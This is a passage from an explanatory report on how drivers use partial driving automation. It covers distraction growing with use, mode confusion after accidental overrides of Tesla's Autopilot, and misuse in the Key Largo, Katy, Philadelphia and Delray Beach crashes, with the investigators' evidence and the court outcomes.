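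Two software updates arrived during the three years of the Volvo study, so Reagan's team split the volunteers into three groups. In the two earlier groups, people were more likely to be distracted while using the automation in the second half of the month than in the first. Distraction did not increase in the last group, but its members were distracted for more than 30% of the time from the start. Reagan could not say whether the updates caused the difference. The researchers had also recruited only people who did a lot of motorway driving for the last group, and these drivers may have needed less time to grow comfortable with the system.

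Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied how people respond to warnings over a month. They lent a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. When the car detected no hands on the wheel for a while, it flashed a blue light and prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If she did nothing, it added one tone, then two. Finally, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked her out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. She could stop the sequence early, without looking at the road, by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

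Mueller and colleagues reasoned that if drivers learned how long they could do other things before the car did anything unpleasant, they would trigger more first reminders over time but fewer escalations. As they predicted, between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles on Autopilot rose by 26%, and escalations fell by 64%. From ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, drivers increasingly looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner once the alert had stopped.

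The escalation figure warrants some caution because drivers let only 72 of the 3,858 reminders escalate, and one person accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. A change in a few people's habits could have moved the total a great deal. Reminders also don't prove inattention, since in about half the cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. The researchers looked closely only at the seconds around reminders, so their results are less informative about drivers' behavior during the rest of each trip.

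It is also unclear whether the drivers became less safe. They responded to reminders faster after the first week, and a driver who looks away often but briefly may be safer than one who looks away for half a minute. IIHS's president, David Harkey, blamed the training the car provides, saying that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

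Other field research is consistent with this, though not all of it examines whether these habits grow with use. The NTSB cites Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021), who found that drivers' average and longest glances away from the road were longer with partial automation than without it. It also cites two papers by Reagan and colleagues, from 2021 and 2025, which found that drivers handled phones and in-car devices more. In the 2025 paper, drivers did considerably more of this with a manufacturer's newer systems, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with its older ones, so drivers may be less attentive in cars that steer better. The AAA Foundation found that attention on easy roads fell over about six weeks, which is consistent with these habits growing with use.

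Some engineers have tried to use this relationship to keep drivers engaged. In 2024 research that the NTSB describes, drivers were more engaged when they shared the steering with the automation, even though the car held its lane less precisely. They could feel that the automation was imperfect. This approach only works in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped in San Antonio.

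### Drivers who kept watching

The largest of these field studies found no such problem. For NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers lent ten cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, about a third of them with both steering and speed automated. They did other things at the wheel, but this was unrelated to whether the automation was on. NHTSA described their behaviour as consistent with active supervision, and they were receptive to requests to intervene.

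The study setup does not explain the disagreement well. NHTSA's drivers and those in the IIHS studies all knew that researchers were recording them, and they borrowed the cars for about the same length of time. But NHTSA's drivers used the automation less, at roughly 590 miles each against more than 850 for the Tesla drivers, so habits had less time to form. The cars may also have differed in how well they steered. If Reagan's comparison of older and newer systems is right, drivers keep their eyes on the road when a car often needs help with the steering.

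Another weakness of the field studies is that drivers choose when to switch the automation on. Someone who already wants to answer a message may switch it on to do so, in which case the automation only makes answering easier. In the Leeds experiments, Jamson and colleagues decided when each person would drive by hand, so their result cannot come from such choices. The field studies extend this earlier simulator finding to real roads and longer use.

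In a 2024 IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, owners of three makes said they were more likely to do other things while using partial automation than while driving by hand, and that it was safer to do them with the automation on. Between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the make, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Those owners also reported doing other things at the wheel more often.

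### Behaviour foreseen, growth unmeasured

By 2013, before the Williston crash, researchers had published a specific prediction that drivers would look elsewhere. In Carsten's experiment, drivers turned to the DVD more when the car controlled the steering than when it controlled the speed. In Jamson's, drivers using the automation watched the road least in light traffic. The San Antonio driver was reading a screen on a quiet road while his car steered. These results match his crash much more closely than a general warning about inattention would, though a single crash cannot confirm either of them.

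The laboratory estimates of how much time drivers would spend on other tasks do not seem to have been too low. In Jamson's Leeds study, drivers had a DVD running for 32.5% of the time, and the last group of Volvo drivers were distracted for a little over 30%. The similarity is partly luck, because the Volvo figure covers many activities and those drivers had not been invited to watch films. Still, a designer who relied on the Leeds figures in 2013 would have predicted the Volvo result fairly well.

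The experimenters did not estimate how much drivers' attention to other tasks would grow with use, though Carsten's figures contained a hint of growth. People who had already experienced automated steering ran the DVD for 43.7% of the final drive, against 23.1% for those who had experienced only automated speed. A little practice may have made them bolder, though the difference could also be chance. Complacency research gave a general reason to expect further growth over months, but nobody had measured it in drivers.

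The experiments gave even less guidance on how drivers would adapt to alerts. GM's 2012 result suggested that alerts and monitoring would bring drivers' attention back to the road, but it could not show what happens after a month, when people know how long they have before the next alert. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people developed, after fairly brief use, a sense of when reminders would start. So researchers could have looked for the habit in a simulator before 2016 by giving drivers a reminder system and a few sessions to learn its timing.

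## Mode confusion: not knowing what the car is doing

A driver who reads a map while her car steers is relying on the car to stay in its lane. If the car stops steering and she does not notice, she is in danger even on an empty road. Pilots experienced this kind of mode confusion long before drivers did.

### From the cockpit to the car

In January 1992 an Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg flew into a mountain, and 87 people died. The pilots set the descent with one knob, and the number they dialled was either an angle or a rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew probably wanted a slope of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute, but had left the autopilot in the rate-of-descent mode and so commanded 3,300 feet a minute.

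Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how airline pilots work with automation, described the general problem in 1995 in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* Simple machines change mode only when someone switches them, so the typical mistake is an action that would have been right in another mode, as at Strasbourg. More capable automation can also change mode by itself, or as a side effect of something the pilot did for another reason, so the typical mistake is to miss the change. Sarter and Woods argued that designers who add modes without helping people keep track of them create new kinds of error.

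A car with partial automation has far fewer modes than an airliner, but a driver can easily change them by accident. These were the main ones in a Tesla on Autopilot during the period that the crash files cover:

| What the driver does | Cruise control | Automated steering |
|---|---|---|
| Lets the car drive | On | On |
| Turns the wheel firmly | On | Off |
| Presses the accelerator | Suspended until she lets go | On |
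| Presses the brake | Off | Off |

In the two middle rows, half of the automation stays on and feels just as it did before. The car still holds its speed after the driver turns the wheel firmly, and it still holds its lane while the driver presses the accelerator.

In 2011, before Autopilot existed, Neville Stanton and two colleagues compared how well three displays helped drivers keep track of a simpler system, a cruise control that could bring the car to a complete stop. Drivers correctly identified more of the changes the system had detected when the display showed what its radar was tracking than when it showed icons. But the radar display also increased their workload, and a display can't help drivers while they are looking at their phones.

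The first reports from real roads came after the Williston crash. In 2017 Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, published a record of six months with her own Tesla Model S. Her problems included mode confusion and unexpected interactions between modes. She was an expert on human supervision of machines and was watching for such errors, so inexperience is not the whole explanation. In 2018 Victoria Banks and her colleagues analysed videos of people driving a Tesla on Autopilot. They also reported mode confusion, although they mainly concluded that drivers became complacent and trusted the car too much. Kyle Wilson and his colleagues studied trust and mode confusion together on the road in 2020. These studies show that the error occurs in ordinary driving, but one diary and a few small groups of volunteers are not enough to establish how often owners make it.

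### Four requirements and a closed investigation

NHTSA had published research on how to design Level 2 systems by 2014, a year before Tesla released Autopilot. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the agency's first Autopilot investigation, takes four requirements from that research. The right-hand column shows what the agency found when it examined Tesla's cars.

| Requirement from 2014 | Tesla's design, as NHTSA described it in January 2017 |
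|---|---|
| Tell the driver the system's limits | Owner's manual, release notes, a user agreement and a message at every activation |
| Monitor the driver's engagement and help maintain it | Steering-wheel sensor, escalating alerts and loss of Autopilot for drivers who ignore them |
| Minimise mode confusion through feedback or warnings | Icons, sounds and a take-over warning after some overrides |
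| Consider restricting the system on unsuitable roads | No restriction on any type of road |

The agency wrote that a driver might not know which mode the car was in after trying and failing to switch on Autosteer, or after overriding it by accident. Tesla had protections against both. A blue icon meant that Autosteer was on, and a grey icon meant that it was available. If the driver pulled the stalk twice to switch on Autosteer and cruise control together when Autosteer was unavailable, neither came on, the icon flashed orange and an alert sounded. This kept her from getting only cruise control when she expected both.

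The main protection after an accidental override was a warning to take over immediately. It appeared if the car crossed a lane line or the road's edge within 40 seconds of the override and detected no hands on the wheel. But people override the steering by pushing or pulling the wheel, so their hands are on it at that moment. A driver who kept holding it firmly enough for the sensor to register would get no such warning as the car left its lane.

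NHTSA also examined crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds after it disengaged. Some appeared to involve mode confusion, but the agency called them isolated events with differing causes and saw no pattern that suggested a defect. It ordered Tesla to explain which kinds of misuse its engineers had considered, which included mode confusion, distraction and use on the wrong roads. The agency concluded that Tesla's measures had dealt with any unreasonable risk. It closed the investigation on 19 January 2017 without identifying a defect, but said this was not a finding that none existed.

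That judgement was defensible given the evidence at the time. The investigation covered 43,781 cars, and drivers had been using Autopilot for little more than a year. NHTSA also calculated that the rate of airbag crashes fell by almost 40% after Tesla installed Autosteer. But that comparison included all the miles the cars covered after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, so it is weak evidence of how well drivers supervised the system. The agency also closed the investigation even though the cars met only three of its own four requirements, even counting partial compliance.

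### Overrides at the wheel

Seven years later, NHTSA reported that in 55 of the 446 crashes it analysed in detail, the driver seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident while cruise control stayed on. Another 56 cases, identified mainly from Tesla's written accounts, brought the total to 111.

A typical crash might begin with a driver at 70 mph who has one hand on the wheel and is looking at her phone. She shifts in her seat and pulls the wheel slightly to the right. The pull exceeds the override threshold, and Autosteer switches off. Cruise control keeps the car at 70 mph, so no loss of speed alerts her to the change, and the car continues in whatever direction she left it pointing.

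The time she has depends on that direction. In a 12-foot lane, a car 6.5 feet wide has 2.75 feet to spare on each side.

| Angle of drift at 70 mph | Time to the lane line | Time to the far edge of a 4-foot shoulder | Time to the far edge of a 10-foot shoulder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 1.5 s | 3.8 s | 7.1 s |
| 2 degrees | 0.8 s | 1.9 s | 3.6 s |
| 3 degrees | 0.5 s | 1.3 s | 2.4 s |

Of the 55 crashes, 43 (78%) happened less than five seconds after the override. A very slight error in direction is enough to cause a crash, and a warning at the lane line might achieve little. A car veering by two degrees crosses a 4-foot shoulder about 1.1 seconds after it reaches the line, but drivers in the Level 2 experiments took an average of 2.14 seconds to take over.

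Tesla's way of monitoring attention may have made accidental overrides more likely. Drivers could respond to its reminders by nudging the wheel without looking at the road, but too much force switched the automated steering off. Someone nudging the wheel while reading could easily push too hard, though NHTSA did not report how many of the 55 overrides happened this way.

Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched off, which NHTSA thought could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving at all. The other carmakers' systems that the agency tested suspended lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed it without any further action from her. With such a system, a clumsy pull on the wheel may cause a wobble, but it does not leave the driver in a mode she did not choose.

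NHTSA concluded that the key contributor to these crashes was driver disengagement combined with the design of Autopilot. Both are needed, because a driver who is watching the road will usually see the car drift and steer it back, even if she doesn't know which mode it is in, and a driver who isn't watching will usually stay in her lane as long as the car is still steering. On this account, mode confusion is dangerous mainly because it leaves a disengaged driver relying on steering that is no longer active.

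The evidence that drivers were confused is indirect. The logs record the force on the wheel and the change of mode, but not what the driver believed. A driver who fell asleep and slumped against the wheel could leave a similar record. The agency said only that drivers "may have" switched the steering off inadvertently or unknowingly.

These crashes were also much less harmful than the frontal collisions. NHTSA counted no deaths among the 111, and one injury among the 55 it studied in detail, whereas the 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. Cars that leave the road at a shallow angle often scrape along a barrier. The low toll may have helped to hide the problem in 2017, when the agency looked only at crashes in which airbags deployed. Tesla's crash data have the same bias, because its cars mostly report crashes in which airbags or similar devices deployed. Airbags deploy in only 18% of the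 crashes that US police record.

Cockpit research partly anticipated these crashes. Two decades before Williston, Sarter and Woods had described the error, in which a person changes the mode as a side effect of another action and does not notice. But they were writing about pilots, and the 2014 requirement to minimise mode confusion was too general to predict errors involving the steering wheel. The most specific warning came in NHTSA's 2017 report, which named accidental override of Autosteer as a source of confusion. The agency had already seen a few cases by then, so this was partly an observation. None of this research estimated how often such errors would lead to a crash.

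### Key Largo

It is much harder to tell whether mode confusion contributed to two fatal crashes in which the driver overrode the automation with the accelerator instead of the steering wheel.

The first crash happened on 25 April 2019 near Key Largo, Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts. George McGee was driving his three-month-old Tesla Model S home on Card Sound Road, an undivided rural road with one lane in each direction. Autopilot was on and limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which suspended the cruise control while the car continued to steer. The display showed a message that cruise control would not brake 66 seconds before the crash.

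Then he dropped his phone and reached down to the floor for it. The road ended at a T-junction visible from at least 1,000 feet away, or 11 seconds at his speed. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it sounded no alert and did not apply its emergency brakes. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. The Tesla hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

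Distraction explains most of this. McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down, and he later agreed that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. In three months he had lost the use of Autopilot 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. When he crashed, he had already lost it once on that trip, and one more chime would have disabled it again.

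His beliefs about the car are less clear. He testified that he knew it would not stop at signs and that watching for them was his job, but that he had thought it would stop for a parked car while on Autopilot. That belief is over-reliance if he held it about Autopilot in general. It is mode confusion if he was right, or roughly right, about the car's normal behaviour but did not realise that pressing the accelerator had suspended part of it. He may have missed the message about braking, or forgotten it by the time he dropped the phone a minute later.

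Six years after the crash, lawyers for the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic emergency braking or only overridden the cruise control. According to Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* (2026), the evidence at trial showed that it had only overridden the cruise control. A driver could hardly have known this from the feel of the pedal.

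Tesla argued that the crash had nothing to do with Autopilot. The company blamed a distracted driver in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, an article on the later ruling, it also argued that McGee had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator. But the car was still steering itself when he bent down, which probably made it easier for him to keep looking for his phone. We can't know whether he would have reached for it without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims' side, conceded that any answer would be speculative and that he might have been distracted in a car without the system.

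In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla said a pretrial agreement would limit what it paid to $172 million, but the plaintiffs disputed this (Michigan Public, 2025). In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal is listed as pending, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked the appeal court in July to throw out the verdict (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

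The verdict does not establish which mode McGee thought he was in, because jurors could find against Tesla without deciding that. They had to decide whether the car was defective and whether Tesla had warned its customers adequately.

### Katy

On 19 June 2026 a man delivering food in Katy, Texas, drove a 2025 Tesla Model 3 into a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), states that he had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction, which the car went straight across at more than 70 mph. It was daylight and the road was dry.

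Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that the driver told police he had changed the music on the touchscreen and eventually "passed out". He did not touch the brake in the last minute. According to court documents described in ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026), the accelerator reached the floor within six seconds and investigators found no mechanical fault. Tests found no sign of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or street drugs. ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026) reports that a Tesla executive said the accelerator was still down after the impact.

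Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of the crash. He may have meant to brake but pressed the accelerator, then pushed harder as the car sped up. He may have fainted with his foot on the accelerator, since a brief faint doesn't always show up in later tests. Or he may have accelerated on purpose. Investigators found that he had searched online for phrases such as "Tesla FSD too timid".

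Those searches also suggest how mode confusion might have started the crash. A driver who finds the car too slow can press the accelerator. If the car kept steering when he did this before, he may expect it to make the next turn too. Marquette Law School's article compares the case with Key Largo and warns that calling the automation "overridden" is probably somewhat misleading, because the accelerator may suspend only part of it. Its author was not certain how Full Self-Driving responds.

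But this explanation covers only the first moments. Impatience with a car's cautious driving could explain why a driver would press the pedal a little, but not why they would hold it to the floor on a residential street that is about to end. At 73 mph no car could have made the turn, whichever mode it was in, and a conscious driver who was watching the road would have seen that. Mode confusion is therefore the weakest of the explanations for Katy, unless the full investigation finds something new. The Associated Press took the preliminary findings to suggest that the software was not to blame. That is reasonable for the acceleration, but the findings leave open what the car did with the steering.

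### Telling the explanations apart

Mode confusion, pedal error and distraction should leave different traces, at least in clear cases.

| Evidence | Mode confusion | Pedal error | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedals and wheel | An override, then no correction | Sudden hard press on the accelerator, brake untouched | No response as the hazard approaches |
| Eyes | May be on the road | Usually on the road | On a phone, a screen or the floor |
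| When the driver sees the danger | Waits for the car to act | Presses harder | Brakes or steers at once, often too late |
| Earlier trips | Similar overrides, with the same misplaced expectation | Often nothing unusual | Repeated attention alerts or phone use |

Key Largo fits the last column well, apart from the pressed accelerator. McGee pressed it because he wanted to go faster, not because he mistook it for the brake, and he never pressed it more than a fifth of the way down. To show that mode confusion contributed, one would need to know whether he behaved differently when he knew that the car would not brake, and logs from his earlier trips could help. If he was just as inattentive with his foot on the accelerator as with it off, he either did not understand that the car would not brake while he pressed it or did not care.

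In the Katy case, the most useful evidence would be a recording of the driver's face and feet. Closed eyes would support his account, while open eyes and a foot that jumps from one pedal towards the other and misses would point to pedal error. Pedal data alone cannot show whether he fainted, made a mistake or acted deliberately, because the accelerator can stay pressed to the floor in all three cases.

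Interpreting the 111 steering overrides also requires gaze data. If a driver looked ahead for several seconds without reacting as her car crossed the lane line, she probably thought it was still steering. If she was looking at her phone, she may have had no belief about the mode until the collision.

Experimenters can find out more directly by stopping a simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking the driver what the car is controlling, a method that Endsley developed for pilots in the 1980s. Crash investigators have to ask afterwards, when the driver knows the outcome and may be facing a lawsuit. Comparing makes of car might be more informative than any interview. If cars that resume steering by themselves hardly ever have this kind of crash on similar roads with similarly inattentive drivers, the unnoticed change of mode is a large part of the cause.

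## Deliberate misuse: wrong roads, speeding, drinking and hidden phones

Texting at the wheel is harder to call an honest mistake than failing to notice that the car has stopped steering. In its 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the NTSB similarly distinguishes intentional misuse from unintentional disengagement, such as mind-wandering, which it attributes mainly to roads where too little demands attention. Its clearest example of intentional misuse is the Mountain View driver, who was playing a game on his phone while the automation was on.

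Some cases fall in between. The San Antonio driver chose to look at his map, but each of his last glances was short enough for the car's monitor to accept. The NTSB therefore describes his disengagement as within the monitor's limits and uses the term "intentional misuse" only for the Philadelphia driver. A driver can also misuse the automation while watching closely, by speeding or using it on an unsuitable road. This is deliberate only if the driver knows it is misuse, and investigators often cannot establish what a driver knew.

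### Choices that experiments remove

In a simulator, the experimenter chooses the road, often sets the speed and expects volunteers to arrive sober. This makes it easier to attribute differences between groups to the automation, but also removes the decisions that make misuse deliberate. Some researchers do give volunteers alcohol before a simulated drive. Their results show how drink affects driving, but not who would choose to drive home after drinking, or whether they would be more likely to switch on the automation.

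Volunteers also have permission for whatever they do, just as the Leeds drivers were allowed to watch DVDs, so an experiment cannot show how many people would text on a motorway when it is against the rules.

Researchers who lend people cars let them choose their own roads and speeds. But the cars contain cameras, which must discourage drunk driving, and the samples are small. Suppose that one driver in 100 would drive drunk with the automation on at least once in a month. Even if the cameras changed nobody's behaviour, a study of 14 drivers, like the one with the borrowed Teslas, would have a 13% chance of including such a driver. With 120 drivers, as in the largest of the field studies, the chance would be 70%. A fleet of two million cars would have 20,000 such drivers.

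### The Philadelphia crash

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, a 23-year-old woman was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E north through Philadelphia on Interstate 95 at about 72 mph, with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. She was in a long-term work zone where signs had lowered the limit from 55 mph to 45, though nobody was working there at that hour.

A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane. According to the NTSB, the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help and was getting out of his car, while the Prius driver stood beside the Elantra. The Ford hit the Elantra from behind and pushed it into the Prius. Both men died, and the Ford's driver had minor injuries. The Ford's recorders showed no braking or evasive steering by the driver or the car.

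She told the police that she had been drinking. About three and a half hours after the crash, a hospital test found 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of the blood. Serum contains more alcohol than whole blood, so the NTSB divided this figure by 1.2 to get about 0.105. It then added the alcohol that her body would have eliminated since the crash, at 0.01 to 0.025 an hour. This gave an estimate of 0.14 to 0.19 at the time of the crash, roughly twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but the level could mean either recent use or, in a frequent user, much earlier use.

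Data that the car had sent to Ford show how she used the automation in the last two minutes.

| Time before the crash | Speed | BlueCruise | Driver's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min 53 s | 77 mph | Available but not on | Off the road |
| 1 min 43 s | 78 mph | On, hands required | On the road |
| 1 min 26 s | 78 mph | On, hands-free | On the road |
| 26 s | 71 mph | On, hands-free | Alert for looking away |
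| 23 s | 71 mph | On, hands-free | On the road |
| Last 5 s | 71–72 mph | On, hands-free | Classed as on the road |

She was driving at 77 mph with her eyes off the road before BlueCruise came on, so she did not start speeding because of the automation. Fading attention is also an unlikely explanation, because the hands-free mode had been on for less than 90 seconds.

The shape of the road allowed a clear view of the Elantra from at least 524 feet away, or about five seconds at her speed. But a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her may have blocked that view for part of that time. Its driver swerved around the stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers. The Ford saved only two seconds of sensor data from before the impact, so the NTSB could not tell when the Genesis had moved aside. The Genesis was already in the next lane when that recording began, with the Ford 209 feet from the Elantra.

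In the worst case, the Genesis would have hidden the Elantra until that moment. A driver going 45 mph who reacted in 1.5 seconds and braked at 0.7 g would then have stopped in about 196 feet, just short of the Elantra. At the Ford's speed of 72 mph, the same driver, even if sober and watching the road, would have hit it at more than 60 mph. The NTSB concluded that the woman had adequate opportunity to respond, but its argument is much stronger for someone driving at the limit. However, the swerve itself was a warning, and she did not react to that either.

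Ford had fitted the car with a version of cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts the speed, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it. They could set this cruise control to allow up to 20 mph over the limit, which would have meant 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB inferred from the car's higher speed that the driver was not using this feature. That inference depends on the camera having read the 45 mph signs, because the car's map still gave the limit as 55 mph, which would have allowed 75 mph.

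The agency listed her speed and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise as contributing to the crash. It concluded that the car's warning and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. It asked Ford to base the permitted margin over the speed limit on the road, the traffic and what the system can handle.

### A phone in the line of sight

For the last five seconds, the Ford's monitor classified the driver as looking through the windscreen, with high confidence. The camera's only photograph, taken two seconds before the impact, shows her sitting upright with both eyes open and her forearms apparently on the steering wheel. At the edge of the picture, her left hand holds a dark object that resembles the bottom of a phone.

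In November 2024, NTSB investigators recreated the scene in a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Michigan. They adjusted the steering column and a stand-in driver's position until the live camera picture matched the crash photograph. The stand-in then looked at a phone held at the top of the wheel, and at markers on and around the windscreen, while a display showed how the driver monitor classified each gaze.

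| Where the stand-in looked | How the monitor classed his gaze |
|---|---|
| Lower part of the windscreen, no phone | Windscreen |
| Just below the windscreen, no phone | Instruments |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone held upright at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |
| Phone held sideways at the top of the wheel | Windscreen |

The camera on the steering column points at the driver's face, so it cannot see a phone held above the wheel. It can track her eyes, but they point in much the same direction whether she is looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. The monitor classified the stand-in correctly when he looked at the top of the wheel itself, presumably because he had to look lower.

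The re-enactment shows that the driver could have used a phone without triggering an alert, but not that she was using one or had discovered the blind spot. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, but they leave out activity in many apps, and investigators never got access to the phone.

The NTSB treated the phone's likely position as a way of avoiding alerts, and therefore as evidence of over-reliance. The alert 26 seconds before the crash partly supports this, since it may have prompted the driver to raise the phone. But people also hold phones at the top of the wheel in cars with no camera, because it lets them look up at the road quickly.

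The NTSB also did not know how much experience the Philadelphia driver had with BlueCruise. The car's registered owner had the same surname, and she told the police that the car was in "auto drive" mode. The NTSB's report nevertheless states that unfamiliarity with the system was not a factor in either Ford crash. The agency had good evidence for this in San Antonio, where the driver had owned his car from new, but hardly any in Philadelphia.

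Alcohol makes it even harder to isolate the effect of the automation. Roughly three in ten US road deaths between 2020 and 2023 happened in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver, and partial automation presumably played no part in most of them. A drunk driver at 72 mph might have hit the Elantra even without BlueCruise. But as in San Antonio, BlueCruise kept the car in its lane, this time on a curve, which made it easier for the driver to keep looking away.

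Research on trust does little to explain such a driver. Parasuraman's volunteers became complacent about a machine while trying to follow instructions, and they would have had no reason to hide what they were doing. The experiments on distraction came closer, showing that people take up other tasks when a car steers itself. But none of them predicted that a driver might pass an eye-tracking camera's check by holding her phone between her eyes and the road.

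### Delray Beach and roads outside the design domain

A different kind of misuse preceded a crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a Tesla Model 3 travelling at 69 mph on US 441 at 6:17 a.m. A lorry leaving a farm by a private drive slowed at a stop sign without stopping and crossed in front of the car at about 11 mph. The Tesla's 50-year-old driver did not brake or steer, and he died when the car passed under the trailer, which sheared off its roof. The car coasted another 1,680 feet.

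As at Williston, the driver was using Autopilot on a road with crossing traffic, which Tesla had not designed it for. He had switched it on only about ten seconds before the impact, so he had not forgotten to switch it off after leaving a motorway. Still, he may not have thought he was breaking a rule, because the car let him switch it on there.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the car driver's inattention, which it put down to over-reliance on the automation. It also found that Tesla had contributed by failing to limit the system to the conditions it was designed for. It criticised NHTSA for not developing a way to check that carmakers had built in such limits. The NTSB had asked six carmakers to build them in in 2017, after the Williston crash.

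NHTSA anticipated this kind of misuse before the first fatal crash. In its 2014 research on Level 2 design, it recommended that engineers consider restricting the system on unsuitable roads. This was design advice, not a finding about how many drivers would use automation on the wrong roads.

In 2022, NHTSA reported on 106 Tesla crashes that it could assess closely. In about a quarter of them, the primary factor appeared to be that the driver was using the system in conditions where, according to the owner's manual, it might not work properly. These conditions included rain, snow and ice as well as roads other than limited-access highways, and NHTSA did not publish separate figures for roads and weather. A driver who switches on Autopilot on US 441 has chosen that road, but the total may also include drivers who met rain halfway through a motorway trip.

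By 2024, NHTSA had counted 145 crashes in which a Tesla left a slippery road, nearly a third of the 467 it considered relevant. None was fatal. The cars generally left their lanes almost as soon as they lost grip, so a more attentive driver might not have prevented these crashes. Drivers would have been safer not using the automation in those conditions.

The NTSB praised Ford for restricting hands-free driving to approved motorways, which rules out a road like US 441. The restriction made no difference in Philadelphia, because Interstate 95 was an approved road and its narrowed lanes were still wide enough for BlueCruise. Ford drivers can also use the hands-on version on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

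### System names and what owners believe

Some misuse may start with a mistaken belief about what the car can do. NHTSA suggested in 2024 that the name "Autopilot" encourages such beliefs by implying that the driver is not in control. The agency noted that other carmakers generally use more cautious words, such as "assist", "sense" or "team".

Eric Teoh of IIHS surveyed about 2,000 drivers for *What's in a Name?* (2020). He asked what would be safe to do while using systems with various names, without saying which company made each one. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names. Six per cent thought it would be safe to nap while using Autopilot, about twice the share for the others. The name itself probably has some effect, but many respondents must have heard of Tesla's system and may have been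 reacting to its reputation.

Owners also learn from using their cars, and what a car lets them do may affect their beliefs more than its name does. The IIHS owner survey that the NTSB cites, which Alexandra Mueller and two colleagues first published in 2022, covered about 600 regular users of three systems. Just over half of the Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with about four in ten Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users. Autopilot would probably have ranked first if names mattered most, but Super Cruise did, and it was the only one of the three designed for hands-free driving.

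Dikmen and Burns (2017), in *Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, surveyed more than 100 Tesla owners, who reported high trust in Autopilot. Owners who trusted it more tended to use it more often and to think they knew more about it. The survey cannot show whether trust leads to more use or the reverse. It suggests that owners who feel well informed are not especially wary, although people are poor judges of their own knowledge.

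Drivers may also trust automation more in some situations than in others. The NTSB cites a 2018 interview study of Tesla drivers as evidence that people may disengage from driving when they think the situation is less risky. Similarly, the Leeds volunteers watched the road least in light traffic.

Mistaken beliefs could explain why a driver would use Autopilot on US 441, but they explain the Philadelphia driver's behaviour much less well, because drink-driving and speeding are illegal whatever the car can do.

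### Manuals, warnings and foreseeable misuse

Carmakers can reply that they have told drivers not to do these things. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times", and repeatedly advises against using hand-held devices. Tesla said in its 2023 recall filing, which NHTSA published, that it intended Autosteer for controlled-access highways, except when it works with a separate feature for city streets. Tesla also said that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to intervene.

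This argument is partly reasonable. A company cannot prevent everything its customers do, and the Philadelphia driver ignored laws that apply in every car. Restrictions also affect careful drivers. If automated steering is often unavailable on roads where they could supervise it safely, they may stop using the system altogether, which Parasuraman and Riley would call disuse.

In 2022, NHTSA set out the opposing principle that a driver's misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the behaviour is foreseeable from the way the system is designed or operates. By the time it closed the investigation in 2024, NHTSA had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. The official title of Tesla's recall is "Autopilot Controls Insufficient to Prevent Misuse".

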